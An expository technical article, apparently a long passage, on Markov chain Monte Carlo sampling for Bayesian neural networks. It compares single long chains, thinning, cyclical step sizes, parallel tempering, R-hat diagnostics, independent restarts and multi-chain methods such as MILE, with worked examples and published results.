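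Slow switching matters only if the modes predict differently. Let $s$ be the share of a prediction's variance due to differences between the modes, and suppose the rest comes from movement within a mode that is independent from step to step. The lag-$k$ autocorrelation is $\rho_k=s(1-2p)^k$, and the autocorrelation time is $\tau=1+s(1-2p)/p$. With a switching probability of $p=0.001$, $\tau$ is 999 if $s=1$ and about 101 if $s=0.1$. It is 1 if $s=0$, as for relabelled copies of the same network. The same chain can therefore have a large effective sample size for the prediction at one input and a small one at another.

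### Why switches can be rare

A chain that has converged spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Let $U$ be the negative log posterior, and let $\Delta U$ be the height of the barrier between two modes, measured from the bottom of one mode to the lowest pass out of it. The density at the pass is $e^{-\Delta U}$ times the density at the bottom. A chain that moves in small steps has to go through the pass, so the time it takes to cross grows roughly as $e^{\Delta U}$. Raising $\Delta U$ from 10 to 20 multiplies that time by about 22,000. A narrow pass increases it further.

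A barrier can be high even if it would hardly show on a training curve, because $U$ sums the loss over all the training examples. With 50,000 images, a rise of 0.001 in the average loss gives $\Delta U=50$, which makes $e^{\Delta U}$ about $5\times10^{21}$.

Langevin sampling can struggle with multiple modes even when there is only one weight to sample. In *Jump-Diffusion Langevin Dynamics for Multimodal Posterior Sampling*, Guidolin, Kungurtsev and Kuželka (2022) ran it for a million iterations on one-dimensional distributions with several modes, and it barely captured the separate modes.

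The estimated effective sample size can be far too high when a chain misses a mode. Suppose $p$ is 0.00001 in the two-mode model. A run of 10,000 steps then has a 90% chance of never leaving its first mode. The usual software measures each state's deviation from that run's own average, so if the run stays in one mode, the estimate doesn't reflect variation between modes. If movement inside the mode is fast, the software can report nearly 10,000 effective draws, even though the run provides only about one effective draw's worth of evidence about the modes' relative weights.

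### Why thinning does not help

Practitioners often thin a chain by keeping only every $m$-th state. The remaining states are less correlated, but there are fewer of them. Geyer proved that for a reversible chain, thinning always makes the average less accurate for the same number of sampling steps.

In the two-mode example with $p=0.001$, keeping every 100th state reduces $\tau$ from 999 to about 10 but leaves only 100 states, so the effective sample size is still about 10. Keeping every 1,000th state leaves 10 states, equivalent to 7.6 independent draws.

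Geyer allows an exception when using a draw takes a lot of computation. If a sampling step takes $A$ units of computation, using a draw takes $B$, and the sampler keeps every $m$th state, the computation needed to reach a given accuracy is proportional to $(Am+B)\tau_m$, where $\tau_m$ is the autocorrelation time of the thinned chain. If $B$ is 100 times $A$, keeping every 100th state in the two-mode example reduces total computation about fiftyfold.

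This exception matters for neural networks because each prediction requires a pass through every stored network. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, estimate that predictions from current sampled networks can require up to 1,000 times the computing resources of predictions from a single network, even when several processors share the work. They still oppose routine thinning and recommend storing most or all draws, then selecting or compressing them for each task. This makes sense when disk space is cheap and different tasks need different draws. But if differences between modes account for most of the variance and the chain switches modes slowly, simple thinning loses very little.

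### Longer trajectories

One way to make a single chain travel further is to use HMC with long trajectories. After 10,000 steps of equal length in random directions, a chain is typically only about 100 step lengths from where it began, whereas the same steps in a straight line would take it 10,000. HMC trajectories bend, so the gain is smaller, but they still explore a broad or winding mode much faster than a random walk.

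Long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) trajectories don't remove the barriers between modes. The simulation nearly conserves energy, so a trajectory can cross a barrier only if it starts with enough energy. A randomly drawn momentum has a kinetic energy above 10 in a given direction about once in 130,000 draws, and above 20 about once in four billion. In *Pseudo-extended Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Nemeth, Lindsten and colleagues, 2019), 10,000 HMC iterations on a mixture of two one-dimensional Gaussians found only one of them.

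HMC did better on the plateau that Baglioni and colleagues found. NUTS, a variant of HMC, left it within a few hundred iterations, but each iteration involves many gradient steps, so the reduction in computation is smaller than the reduction in iterations. Izmailov and colleagues tested how far HMC travels in larger networks, as discussed later.

### Cyclical step sizes

A large step can carry a chain over a barrier, but it also distorts the distribution being sampled. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, therefore alternate between large and small steps. They divide $K$ iterations into $M$ cycles of length $L=\lceil K/M\rceil$ and set the step size at iteration $k$ to

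$$\alpha_k=\frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left[\cos\left(\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{mod}(k-1,L)}{L}\right)+1\right].$$

The step size starts each cycle at $\alpha_0$ and falls smoothly almost to zero. During the first part of the cycle, the algorithm takes ordinary training steps without added noise and keeps no draws. It then adds the noise that SGLD requires and starts collecting draws. The next cycle begins with a large step size again, which can push the network out of its current mode.

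Zhang and colleagues first tested this cyclical SGLD on a mixture of 25 Gaussians in two dimensions. Four chains of 50,000 iterations found all 25 modes, whereas four ordinary SGLD chains found only four modes. They then trained image classifiers with four cycles of 50 epochs each, keeping three draws per cycle. The table gives the test errors in per cent. A snapshot ensemble uses the same step-size cycles but optimises instead of sampling and keeps one network per cycle.

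| Method | Total epochs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SGLD chain | 200 | 5.20 | 23.23 |
| Four SGLD chains of 100 epochs | 400 | 5.11 | 21.16 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 200 | 4.46 | 20.83 |
| One cyclical SGLD chain | 200 | 4.29 | 20.55 |
| Four SGLD chains of 200 epochs | 800 | 4.15 | 20.29 |

One cyclical chain beat four short chains that used twice as many epochs, and nearly matched four full-length chains that used four times as many. But the snapshot ensemble achieved 81% of the cyclical chain's improvement over a single SGLD chain on CIFAR-10, and 90% on CIFAR-100. So most of the benefit seems to come from visiting several solutions, and only a little from sampling around each one.

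The method also gives up the main advantage of a long chain, because the mode each cycle reaches depends on the optimiser and nothing makes the chain visit modes in proportion to their posterior probability. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for the cyclical step sizes, but their proof leaves out the optimisation stage. They propose weighting the draws from different cycles, but suggest that equal weights are good enough in practice because the draws have similar likelihoods. Draws with similar likelihoods can still need different weights, since a wide mode holds more probability than a narrow one of the same height. In effect, cyclical SGLD is a series of restarts that each begin from the previous solution instead of from random network weights.

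A 2025 variant, *ReBaPL*, adds a repulsive term that pushes each new cycle away from the end of the previous one. In a two-mode illustration, this sends the chain to the second mode. The repulsion makes the chain less likely to revisit the same solution, but it doesn't establish how much weight the new one should get.

Guidolin and colleagues keep the weights correct by adding an acceptance test. Their chain occasionally proposes a jump to a point $w'$ drawn from a fixed distribution $q$, and accepts it with probability

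$$\min\left[1,\frac{p(w'\mid D)\,q(w)}{p(w\mid D)\,q(w')}\right].$$

They prefer this to multiple starting points because moving to a new start without such a test biases the result, and because the number of starts would have to suit the number of modes. A good $q$ is hard to find. A random guess at all the weights of a large network almost never fits the data, so the chain would reject nearly every jump. The network in their experiments had hidden layers of only 8, 8 and 4 units.

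### Parallel tempering

Parallel tempering lowers the barriers between modes while still giving each mode its correct weight. *Bayesian inference for hidden Markov models under genuine multimodality* (2026) credits it to Geyer in 1991 and, independently, to the physicists Hukushima and Nemoto in 1996. The method runs several copies of the chain, called replicas, in parallel at different temperatures. A replica at temperature $T$ samples from a density proportional to $\exp(-U(w)/T)$, so a barrier of 20 at $T=1$ becomes 2 at $T=10$.

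1. Move each replica with an ordinary sampler at its own temperature.
2. Propose that a colder replica with weights $w_c$ and temperature $T_c$ exchange weights with a hotter neighbour at $w_h$ and $T_h$.
3. Accept the swap with probability $\min\big[1,\exp\big((1/T_c-1/T_h)(U(w_c)-U(w_h))\big)\big]$.

A proposed swap always succeeds if the hotter replica has weights with a lower $U$, and sometimes succeeds otherwise. For temperatures 1 and 2, a swap that would raise $U$ by 4 in the colder replica has probability $e^{-2}$, or 14%. This rule preserves the joint distribution of all the replicas, so the replica at $T=1$ still visits each mode in proportion to its posterior probability. The Bayesian model average uses only the draws from that replica. Geyer treats the linked replicas as one Markov chain and recommends a single long run of the whole system.

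Large networks cause two problems. The first is that they need many temperatures. For a posterior shaped like a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, $U$ averages about $dT/2$ above its minimum at temperature $T$. If neighbouring temperatures differ by a factor $r$, the exponent in the swap rule averages $-d(r-1)^2/(2r)$. With a million weights and $r=2$ this is −250,000, so swaps almost never happen. For the average to be −1, neighbouring temperatures must differ by only about 0.14%, and reaching $T=10$ from $T=1$ then takes about 1,600 replicas. Tempering only the likelihood, a common choice, helps if the data leave many directions in weight space unconstrained.

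Weights that enter at the hot end must also travel down through all the replicas. If swaps move them up and down at random, the time this takes grows with the square of the number of replicas. Alternating swaps between even and odd pairs in a fixed order keeps the weights moving in one direction for longer, so the time can grow only in proportion to the number of replicas. Syed, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues (2019) showed in *Non-Reversible Parallel Tempering* that such schemes outperform reversible ones. But Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Non-reversible Parallel Tempering for Deep Posterior Approximation* that much of this gain disappears with large datasets, where users can run few replicas and few swaps succeed.

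The second problem is that mini-batches give only a noisy estimate of $U$. The exponential in the swap rule turns symmetric noise into a bias towards accepting swaps. *Morephy-Net* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting $(1/T_c-1/T_h)\sigma^2$ from the estimated difference in $U$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. For example, with batches of 100 from 50,000 images and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the loss between images, the estimate of the total loss has a standard deviation of 2,500. For temperatures 1 and 2, the correction is then about 3 million, which rules out practically every swap. Larger batches and closer temperatures reduce the correction but add to the computation.

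Deng and colleagues make the method more practical by using ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a large, constant learning rate for exploration. Researchers are also applying tempering to new kinds of network, such as neural operators, which map one function to another, for example in physical simulations. *Morephy-Net* and *Architecture-Aware Mixed Precision for Replica-Exchange Training of Geometry-Aware Neural Operators* (2026) both combine replica exchange with SGLD for these networks. Establishing that the coldest replica weights its modes correctly would require many round trips between modes, even if the network predicts well. The two-mode model suggests that ten switches still leave an error of about 0.16 in the weights.

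Sommer and Rügamer are sceptical of cyclical step sizes and tempered Langevin sampling in high dimensions, because autocorrelation makes exploring one region after another inefficient. However, they count Deng and colleagues' parallel tempering among the parallel methods that have outperformed purely sequential ones. Its replicas explore at the same time, so it shares the main practical advantage of running several chains.

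## The case for a new random start for every draw

A chain that has missed part of the posterior can look just like one that has converged. Gelman and Rubin (1992), in *A Single Series from the Gibbs Sampler Provides a False Sense of Security*, therefore argued for several runs from widely spread starting points to detect such failures. They still expected each run to be long. The much more extreme approach of taking only one draw from each random start removes the correlation between draws, but also the information that Gelman and Rubin used to check convergence.

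### Two runs that settle in different places

Gelman and Rubin's example was the Ising model, a grid of magnetic sites that each point up or down and tend to point the same way as their neighbours. They wanted the distribution of the correlation between neighbouring sites on a 100 by 100 grid. Its theoretical mean is nearly 0.9 and its theoretical standard deviation is about 0.01. They used the Gibbs sampler, which updates one site at a time given the current state of the others.

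The first run started with every site set at random, so the correlation was near 0. In a plot of the first 500 steps, the correlation seemed to level off after about 300. The next 1,500 steps showed that it had not, but by the end it seemed to have settled. A second run started with a correlation of 1 and also seemed to settle within 2,000 steps, but at a higher value. At least one of the runs had to be wrong, and neither showed any sign of it on its own.

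The correlation has a single-peaked, roughly Gaussian distribution in this model, so a sampler can give misleading results simply by moving slowly. Gelman and Rubin made the same objection to Geweke's time-series methods for checking a single chain, arguing that one sequence can't reveal dependence that lasts longer than the sequence.

### R-hat

R-hat turns the comparison between runs into a number. Gelman and Rubin presented the approach in *Inference from Iterative Simulation Using Multiple Sequences* (1992), and Gelman, in *Inference and Monitoring Convergence*, gives a simple version of the formula. One starts $m$ chains at points more widely spread than the posterior, discards the first half of each and keeps the remaining $n$ states. Let $\psi$ be any single quantity of interest, such as the probability that the network gives to one class for one image. If chain $i$ has mean $\bar\psi_i$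 and variance $s_i^2$, and $\bar\psi$ is the overall mean, then

$$B=\frac{n}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\bar\psi_i-\bar\psi)^2,\qquad W=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^2,\qquad \hat R=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{n-1}{n}W+\frac1n B}{W}}.$$

$W$ is the average variance within a chain, and $B/n$ is the variance of the chain means. Before convergence, $W$ tends to be too small because no chain has covered the whole posterior, and the numerator of $\hat R$ tends to be too large because the chains still reflect their widely spread starting points. Both approach the true variance as the chains get longer, so $\hat R$ falls towards 1.

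Suppose the average probability of a class is 0.3 in one chain of 1,000 states and 0.5 in another, and the standard deviation within each chain is 0.05. Then $W=0.0025$ and $B/n=0.02$, so $\hat R$ is about 3. The estimated standard deviation rises from 0.05 to 0.15 when the two chains are combined. Gelman generally continued until every quantity had an $\hat R$ below 1.1 or 1.2. *Nested R̂*, by Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues, cites a newer and stricter threshold of 1.01.

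For neural networks, R-hat is most useful when computed on predictions, because chains in relabelled copies of the same network can have different weights no matter how long they run.

An R-hat near 1 shows only that the chains agree. If every run had stopped on the plateau that Baglioni and colleagues found, R-hat could still have been near 1. The starting points also have to cover the important regions. Gelman advises starting at least one chain at each mode or, if there are many modes, using a sampler that jumps between them frequently. Neither is easy for a large network, because nobody knows where all its modes are and most samplers rarely jump between them.

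### Several long chains instead of many short ones

Gelman recommends at least two chains and typically uses four or more. In the comments on his blog post *Let's play Twister, let's play Risk*, he objected to an example in which Geyer ran 50 chains of 200 iterations each. The chains clearly disagreed, and Gelman thought the comparison was useful because it showed that 200 iterations were too few. He wrote that he did not recommend "many short runs" and would run four chains until they mixed well.

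Gelman gets more information from those four 1,000-step chains by discarding the first half of each and splitting the rest in two, which gives eight sequences of 250 steps. If a chain is still drifting, its two sequences have different means, which raises R-hat.

In the same discussion, Radford Neal said that the main reason to use several chains is uncertainty about how fast they converge. Geyer and Gelman both reject runs that are too short, so they agree on more than their dispute suggests. Anyone who wants a new start for every draw needs to show that each run is long enough.

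### One draw per initialisation

Marek, Paige and Izmailov used one draw per start on a large scale in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*. They were studying priors and wanted accurate samples from many posteriors to compare them fairly. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10.

Starting every draw from a new random point is meant to avoid correlated draws, which explore the posterior's many modes slowly. Separate runs are also easy to spread over the cores of a TPU, a chip designed for training neural networks. The sampler can then use fairly small batches without much overhead.

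For most experiments, a run went as follows.

1. Start from random weights with a high learning rate and a temperature of zero, which means no added noise. For the first third of the run, this is ordinary optimisation, and it quickly takes the network to a nearby mode.
2. Raise the temperature steadily during the second third, so that the network starts to explore around that mode.
3. Hold the temperature at its final value for the last third. The learning rate, which began to fall halfway through the run, continues down to zero to reduce discretisation error.
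4. Keep the final weights as one draw and discard everything else.

For their main comparisons, Marek and colleagues used 8 draws of 10,000 epochs each and repeated the whole procedure three times to obtain error bars. Another experiment covered 240 posteriors, one for each combination of 15 prior widths and 16 temperatures. It used 16 draws of 1,000 epochs each per posterior, the lowest sampling quality in the paper, for a total of 3.84 million epochs, not counting tuning runs. All the ResNet-20 experiments together took about 30 million epochs. According to the paper, the HMC sampling by Izmailov and colleagues took over 60 million epochs for a ResNet-20 posterior.

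Random starts sometimes failed with one of the new priors, which strongly favours confident predictions. At its stronger settings, runs from random weights ended with 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Marek and colleagues attribute this to the gradient-based sampler, not the posterior. If a network starts with a wrong prediction, the prior's gradient can make it more confident in that prediction. They avoided the problem by starting from a trained network with 100% training accuracy instead of random weights.

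### Did the runs converge?

Ordinary R-hat requires the variance within each chain, which cannot be calculated from one state per run. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* reports R-hat only for a small two-dimensional classification problem, sampled with two HMC chains. It was 1.00 for the predictions and at most 1.05 for the weights. These values are good evidence of convergence for the small network, but they don't show whether SGHMC converged on ResNet-20.

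For ResNet-20, the evidence of convergence is indirect. The runs were long, and eight draws matched or slightly exceeded the test accuracy in earlier work, but a chain can reach high accuracy without converging.

A more informative check compared runs started from a trained network with runs started from random weights. At first, the runs from a trained network gave the wrong classes probabilities similar to those from a cold posterior, one sampled at a temperature below 1. By the end, the distribution of their predicted log-probabilities matched that of the other runs. This is close to what Gelman and Rubin had in mind, since very different starting points led to the same result. However, the check covers only one summary of the predictions on the training data, and two sets of runs can agree on that summary while favouring different modes.

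Marek and colleagues did not compare their ResNet-20 draws with HMC reference draws because they thought HMC would take too much computation. The existing draws from Izmailov and colleagues would not have been a direct substitute, because they came from a different posterior. Izmailov and colleagues had turned off data augmentation (the random flipping and cropping of training images), while Marek and colleagues used it.

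Nested R-hat, the diagnostic that Margossian and colleagues propose, can test convergence even with one draw per chain. It puts the chains into groups, and all chains in a group start from the same point but use different random numbers. If $B_g$ is the variance of the group means and $W_g$ is the average variance within a group, then

$$\hat R_{\text{nested}}=\sqrt{1+\frac{B_g}{W_g}}.$$

If the chains still depend on their starting point, the group means stay apart no matter how many chains each group contains. Once that dependence is gone, the means differ only by random scatter, which shrinks as the groups grow. With one draw per chain and $M$ chains per group, $B_g/W_g$ is then about $1/M$, so the diagnostic should fall to 1.01 only with about 50 chains per group.

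Four such groups would require 200 runs of 10,000 epochs each, or 2 million epochs for one posterior, compared with 80,000 for the eight draws in the main experiments. Margossian and colleagues also derive a correction that removes the contribution of random scatter, so smaller groups could be enough, but a test with only a few chains would be noisy. Marek and colleagues gave every draw its own initialisation, so their draws cannot be grouped this way afterwards.

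### A comparison with equal budgets

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) directly compares many short chains with one long one. Its posterior is over models of what people want a robot to do, based on how they rank its movements, rather than over neural network weights. Since different people may want different things, each model contains several reward functions, each scoring the movements by one person's preferences.

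Their demonstration used two reward functions with one weight each, and assumed that each function was equally likely to have produced any given ranking. The data were two rankings that put an item with value 50 and an item with value −50 in opposite orders. The natural explanation is that one function has a positive weight and the other a negative weight. Either function could have the positive weight, so the posterior has two modes.

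Myers and colleagues sampled a posterior with two modes in two ways. They ran 100 chains for 20 steps each and kept only the last state of each chain. They also ran one chain for 2,000 steps, discarded the first 200 and kept every 18th state after that. Each method took 2,000 steps in total and produced 100 draws. In their plots, the draws from the short chains were spread far more evenly over the two modes, and Myers and colleagues concluded that these draws represented the posterior better.

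An even spread is correct here because the modes are mirror images and each holds exactly half the probability. But the starting points alone could have produced it. If the starting distribution is symmetric between the two reward functions, each chain is equally likely to end in either mode, even if no chain ever crosses between them. Myers and colleagues do not say how they chose the starting points.

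A posterior with unequal modes would have been a better test. In the earlier example of a slowly switching chain, mode A holds 90% of the probability. If half of 100 such chains start in each mode, only about 52% are expected to be in A after 20 steps. The draws would look well spread but give the modes the wrong weights. Starting all 100 chains in one mode would also have shown whether 20 steps were enough for them to spread out.

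The two modes in the demonstration are also relabelled copies of each other. Swapping the two reward functions does not change the predicted rankings, just as swapping two hidden units does not change a network's output. The single chain's uneven spread over the modes therefore did not harm its predictions. The comparison shows that many starts can cover several modes with little computation, but it is weak evidence that they give a better model average.

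For the reward-learning experiments, Myers and colleagues ran 100 longer chains of 200 steps each. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) repeats the 20-step demonstration with the same settings and does not add a test of the mode weights.

### What independence buys

If every run is long enough to produce a true posterior draw, the variance of an average over $K$ restarts is exactly $V/K$, where $V$ is the variance across the posterior. The error bar is $s/\sqrt K$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $K$ results, and there is no autocorrelation time to estimate. If eight networks give a class an average probability of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error bar is about 0.07, though this is a rough estimate with so few draws.

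A single chain can report a tiny error because it has never left its first mode. Restarts are less vulnerable to this if different initialisations lead to different modes, since the disagreement then appears in $s$. They can still all share the same bias. If a run of the chosen length gives a result that is off by $b$ on average, and its variance across restarts is $V_{\text{run}}$, then

$$\text{expected squared error}=b^2+\frac{V_{\text{run}}}{K}.$$

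Adding restarts reduces only the second term. Suppose $b$ is 0.05 and the standard deviation across restarts is 0.2. With 100 restarts, the error bar is 0.02, but the typical error is about 0.054. Ten thousand restarts would shrink the error bar to 0.002 and leave the typical error at about 0.05.

Independent restarts also don't make the sampler move faster. If a chain's draws stay correlated for a long time, the chain will usually depend on its starting weights for a long time too. Restarting can therefore replace correlation between draws with dependence on the initialisation, and may sample the modes in the wrong proportions.

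The clearest practical gain is parallelism. The runs do not need to exchange information, so with $K$ machines, $K$ draws take about as long as one. A single chain cannot be split up this way.

Margossian and colleagues measured the effect of running more chains on a curved two-dimensional distribution. After 100 warm-up iterations, four chains needed another 600 to 700 iterations to reach the accuracy of 100 independent draws, whereas 512 chains needed one. On one graphics processor, running 512 chains took 3.07 seconds, compared with 2.42 seconds for four chains of the same length. A large neural network can use a whole processor by itself, so the same speed-up would require far more hardware, and each draw would still need its own warm-up.

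## The case for several chains started from trained networks

A run that supplies only one draw spends most of its computation reaching a good region of weight space, then stops without sampling further there. A compromise between independent restarts and a single long chain is to train $K$ networks by ordinary optimisation from different random initialisations, start a Markov chain at each trained network, and pool the draws. The pooled draws should vary between modes because of the different initialisations and within each mode because of the chains.

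### From deep ensembles to pooled chains

Without the chains, the trained networks form a deep ensemble, a method that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. They can be trained in parallel, and the method has become a standard baseline for uncertainty in neural networks. But each network is the end point of an optimisation, so the ensemble leaves out the nearby weight settings that fit the data about equally well.

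*Scalable Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Network Potentials* (2022) describes running several chains as a trade-off between how many modes are sampled and how thoroughly each is explored. A deep ensemble is one extreme, with many modes and no exploration, and sampling in a single mode is the other. The total computation is roughly the computation per update times the number of steps times the number of chains. *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo* (2025) argues that an ensemble of short chains can reasonably replace a deep ensemble, and notes that few researchers have tried this for neural networks.

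Training and sampling are also close relatives mathematically. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, put both in one family of equations. In its simplest form,

$$dw=\frac1N\nabla\log p(w\mid D)\,dt+\sqrt{\frac{2T}{N}}\,dB,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $T$ is the temperature and $dB$ is random noise. At $T=1$, the stationary distribution is the posterior. At $T=0$ the noise disappears, which leaves gradient-based training. Adding this noise to every member of a deep ensemble and keeping each member's last state gives one draw per restart, with the posterior as the target.

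Duffield and colleagues add that the noise is very small when $N$ is large, so an ordinary deep ensemble already approximates the posterior with a small bias. This holds only for directions in weight space that the data constrain. In the other directions, the noise accumulates until the weights spread over the full width of the prior, however large $N$ is. The predictions may still have little bias, since many of those directions hardly affect the network's output.

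### Chains that get stuck at random weights

Starting chains from trained networks was originally a remedy for chains that failed almost immediately. In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) ran NUTS, the self-tuning form of HMC, on small regression networks and counted the chains that predicted better than a linear regression. With one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units, only 14% of the chains did so on a concrete-strength dataset, and 31% on a building-energy dataset.

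In the chains that failed, NUTS started with large steps and rejected almost all of them. It then cut the step size until it accepted moves again, but by then the steps were so small that the chain barely left its starting weights. In one example, most chains had got stuck this way in fewer than 100 warm-up iterations.

Sommer and colleagues trained the networks first and started the chains from the trained weights, which left the prior and the posterior unchanged. With 1,000 draws, the resulting models beat linear regression on all six test datasets. These chains needed 100 warm-up iterations, whereas the best chains started from random weights had needed 10,000.

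Keeping only each chain's starting weights gives a deep ensemble, so comparing the full chains with that ensemble shows what sampling adds. On the airfoil dataset, which concerns aircraft wing noise, the log-likelihood rose from 0.19 for the deep ensemble to 0.50 with ten draws and 0.58 with 1,000. Ten draws were enough to beat the deep ensemble on five of the six datasets. On the concrete dataset, however, the RMSE was 0.32 for the deep ensemble, 0.70 with 100 draws and 0.31 with 1,000. The result with 100 draws was worse than linear regression's 0.63. It also varied enormously between data splits, which suggests that a few bad draws can make the predicted mean inaccurate.

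Sommer and colleagues also suggest why a dozen chains might be enough even though the posterior has a huge number of modes. In a seven-layer network, the weights in the first and last layers stayed in separate modes, while those in the middle layers moved much more freely. They infer that the number of modes the chains must cover does not simply grow with the size of the network. But separation in the weights is only indirect evidence, because relabelled copies of the same network also look separate.

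### MILE step by step

NUTS made the design slow, because it decides for each draw how many gradient steps to take and often takes the maximum. In Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles (MILE), Sommer and colleagues replaced it with a sampler in which the weights move at constant speed and only their direction changes:

$$dw=u\,dt,\qquad du=(I-uu^\top)\Big(\frac{1}{d-1}\nabla\log p(w\mid D)\,dt+\eta\,dB\Big).$$

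Here $u$ is the unit vector in the direction of travel, and $d$ is the number of weights. The factor $I-uu^\top$ removes any push along $u$, so the gradient and the noise can only change the chain's direction. The constant $\eta$ determines how quickly the chain loses its earlier direction. As the step size approaches zero, the stationary distribution of the weights approaches the posterior.

The full procedure is as follows.

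1. Train $K$ networks, usually 12, from different random initialisations. Stop each one early, based on its performance on a validation set.
2. Start a chain at each trained network and run it for 40,000 steps while tuning the step size, beginning with the optimiser's learning rate. Tolerate a fairly large simulation error at first and reduce the tolerance steadily, so that the chain explores more at the start.
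3. Run another 5,000 steps to measure how much the weights vary. This gives a first estimate of how far the chain should travel before it forgets its direction.
4. Use 5,000 more steps to measure the autocorrelation and refine that estimate.
5. Run 10,000 sampling steps. Keep every tenth state for 1,000 draws per chain, or every hundredth for 100 draws if memory is short.
6. Average the predictions of all the draws from all the chains with equal weight.

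Each step takes two gradient evaluations, so a chain always uses 120,000. In tests on larger networks, NUTS used about 1.1 million to produce 1,000 draws. Because the number is fixed, parallel chains also finish together, whereas with NUTS the ensemble has to wait for the slowest chain.

The sampler needed the new tuning even with the good starting points. When Sommer and colleagues ran the original version from the same trained networks, between 78% and 86% of the chains broke down numerically on each of four datasets, while none of the MILE chains did.

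### Why a trained network still needs warm-up

A chain that starts at a good network can still need the 50,000 preparatory steps, because a trained network can have a higher posterior density than almost any draw from the posterior. The airfoil network in the MILE experiments has 402 weights. If its posterior were a standard Gaussian in 402 dimensions, the density would be highest at the centre, yet more than 99% of draws would lie between 18 and 22 units away from it, because the far greater volume at that distance more than makes up for the lower density. Statisticians call the region that holds nearly all the probability the typical set.

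A chain that starts at the centre of a mode must first move out to the typical set. Its early states stay close to the trained network, so including them would understate the uncertainty within the mode. With early stopping, training may end before it reaches a posterior mode, so the starting point can be neither the best-scoring network nor a typical draw.

The 100 warm-up iterations in the 2024 experiments may take about as much computation as MILE's 50,000 steps, because one NUTS iteration can use many more gradient evaluations than one MILE step. Sommer and colleagues report that NUTS often needs more than 90,000 gradient evaluations to warm up on these problems. MILE uses 80,000 in its first tuning phase and a total of 100,000 across all three phases.

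Even this much warm-up does not make the chains converge fully. Sommer and colleagues split each chain into four parts and computed R-hat between the parts. The values were better than for NUTS but remained clearly above 1.1, so the distribution of the weights was still changing along the chain. Some of that movement may have no effect on predictions. A much longer warm-up slightly improved the results on the bikesharing dataset, but they did not think the improvement was worth the computation. They accept that the trained starting points bias the draws, in exchange for more stable sampling. Sommer and Rügamer say more generally that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large Bayesian neural network with a realistic amount of computation, and they defend sampling as a better approximation than the alternatives.

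### Results on six regression datasets

The main test used ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. The table gives the log-likelihood on held-out data, averaged over three data splits, and the time in minutes. Sampling times exclude training time. The NUTS chains also started from the trained networks.

| Dataset | Deep ensemble | NUTS chains | MILE | Training time | Extra time, NUTS | Extra time, MILE |
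|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.024 | 0.558 | 0.612 | 0.62 | 2.25 | 0.84 |
| Bikesharing | 0.390 | 0.625 | 0.645 | 5.67 | 48.29 | 5.40 |
| Concrete | −0.072 | 0.301 | 0.336 | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.77 |
| Energy | 1.227 | 2.072 | 2.300 | 0.39 | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| Protein | −1.024 | −0.760 | −0.750 | 12.37 | 152.85 | 19.50 |
| Yacht | 1.623 | 2.674 | 2.859 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

MILE beat the deep ensemble by a wide margin on every dataset. On airfoil, the difference of 0.588 means MILE gave the true answers a geometric average of about 1.8 times as much probability density. Its lead over the NUTS chains was much smaller and clearly exceeded the reported errors only on the energy dataset. Its main advantage over NUTS was speed, especially on the two largest datasets, where sampling took about an eighth or a ninth of the time.

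Sommer and colleagues put the total time at roughly twice that of a deep ensemble. That is accurate for bikesharing, but the ratio was about 3.3 for concrete and 5 for yacht. A fairer comparison would use a deep ensemble large enough to take the same amount of time. Sommer and Rügamer tried this on airfoil with a slightly deeper network. The ensemble needed 35 members to match a single chain of 1,000 draws, and training them took longer than training one network and sampling from it. This is strong evidence that sampling around a solution can help more than finding many further solutions, though it comes from one small problem.

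Calibration improved less consistently. On the energy dataset, the average gap between the nominal and actual coverage of the prediction intervals fell from 0.215 with the deep ensemble to 0.061 with MILE. On airfoil, concrete and protein, the gap was slightly larger with MILE, but the difference was within the margin of error.

### What the extra chains add

MILE combines sampling around each solution with averaging over several solutions. Sommer and colleagues also measured each part separately on a set of classification tasks. The table shows the log-likelihood for a typical trained network, a typical single chain, a deep ensemble and the full method. IMDB contains film reviews, MNIST contains small images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains small images of clothing.

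| Task | Weights | One network | One chain | Deep ensemble | MILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 850 | −0.404 | −0.168 | −0.309 | −0.167 |
| Income | 2,386 | −0.334 | −0.315 | −0.318 | −0.313 |
| IMDB, all weights sampled | 68,448 | −0.550 | −0.546 | −0.544 | −0.544 |
| IMDB, fixed word embeddings | 55,778 | −0.591 | −0.583 | −0.562 | −0.481 |
| IMDB, fixed embeddings, larger | 106,190 | −0.509 | −0.493 | −0.507 | −0.491 |
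| MNIST, small CNN | 7,452 | −0.299 | −0.209 | −0.179 | −0.129 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small CNN | 7,452 | −0.725 | −0.684 | −0.486 | −0.430 |
| Fashion-MNIST, larger CNN | 61,706 | −0.361 | −0.225 | −0.227 | −0.216 |

The strongest evidence for several chains comes from the small convolutional network (CNN) on Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy was 0.742 for one network, 0.767 for one chain, 0.863 for the deep ensemble and 0.885 for MILE. One chain achieved 14% of MILE's improvement in log-likelihood over a single network, while the deep ensemble achieved 81%.

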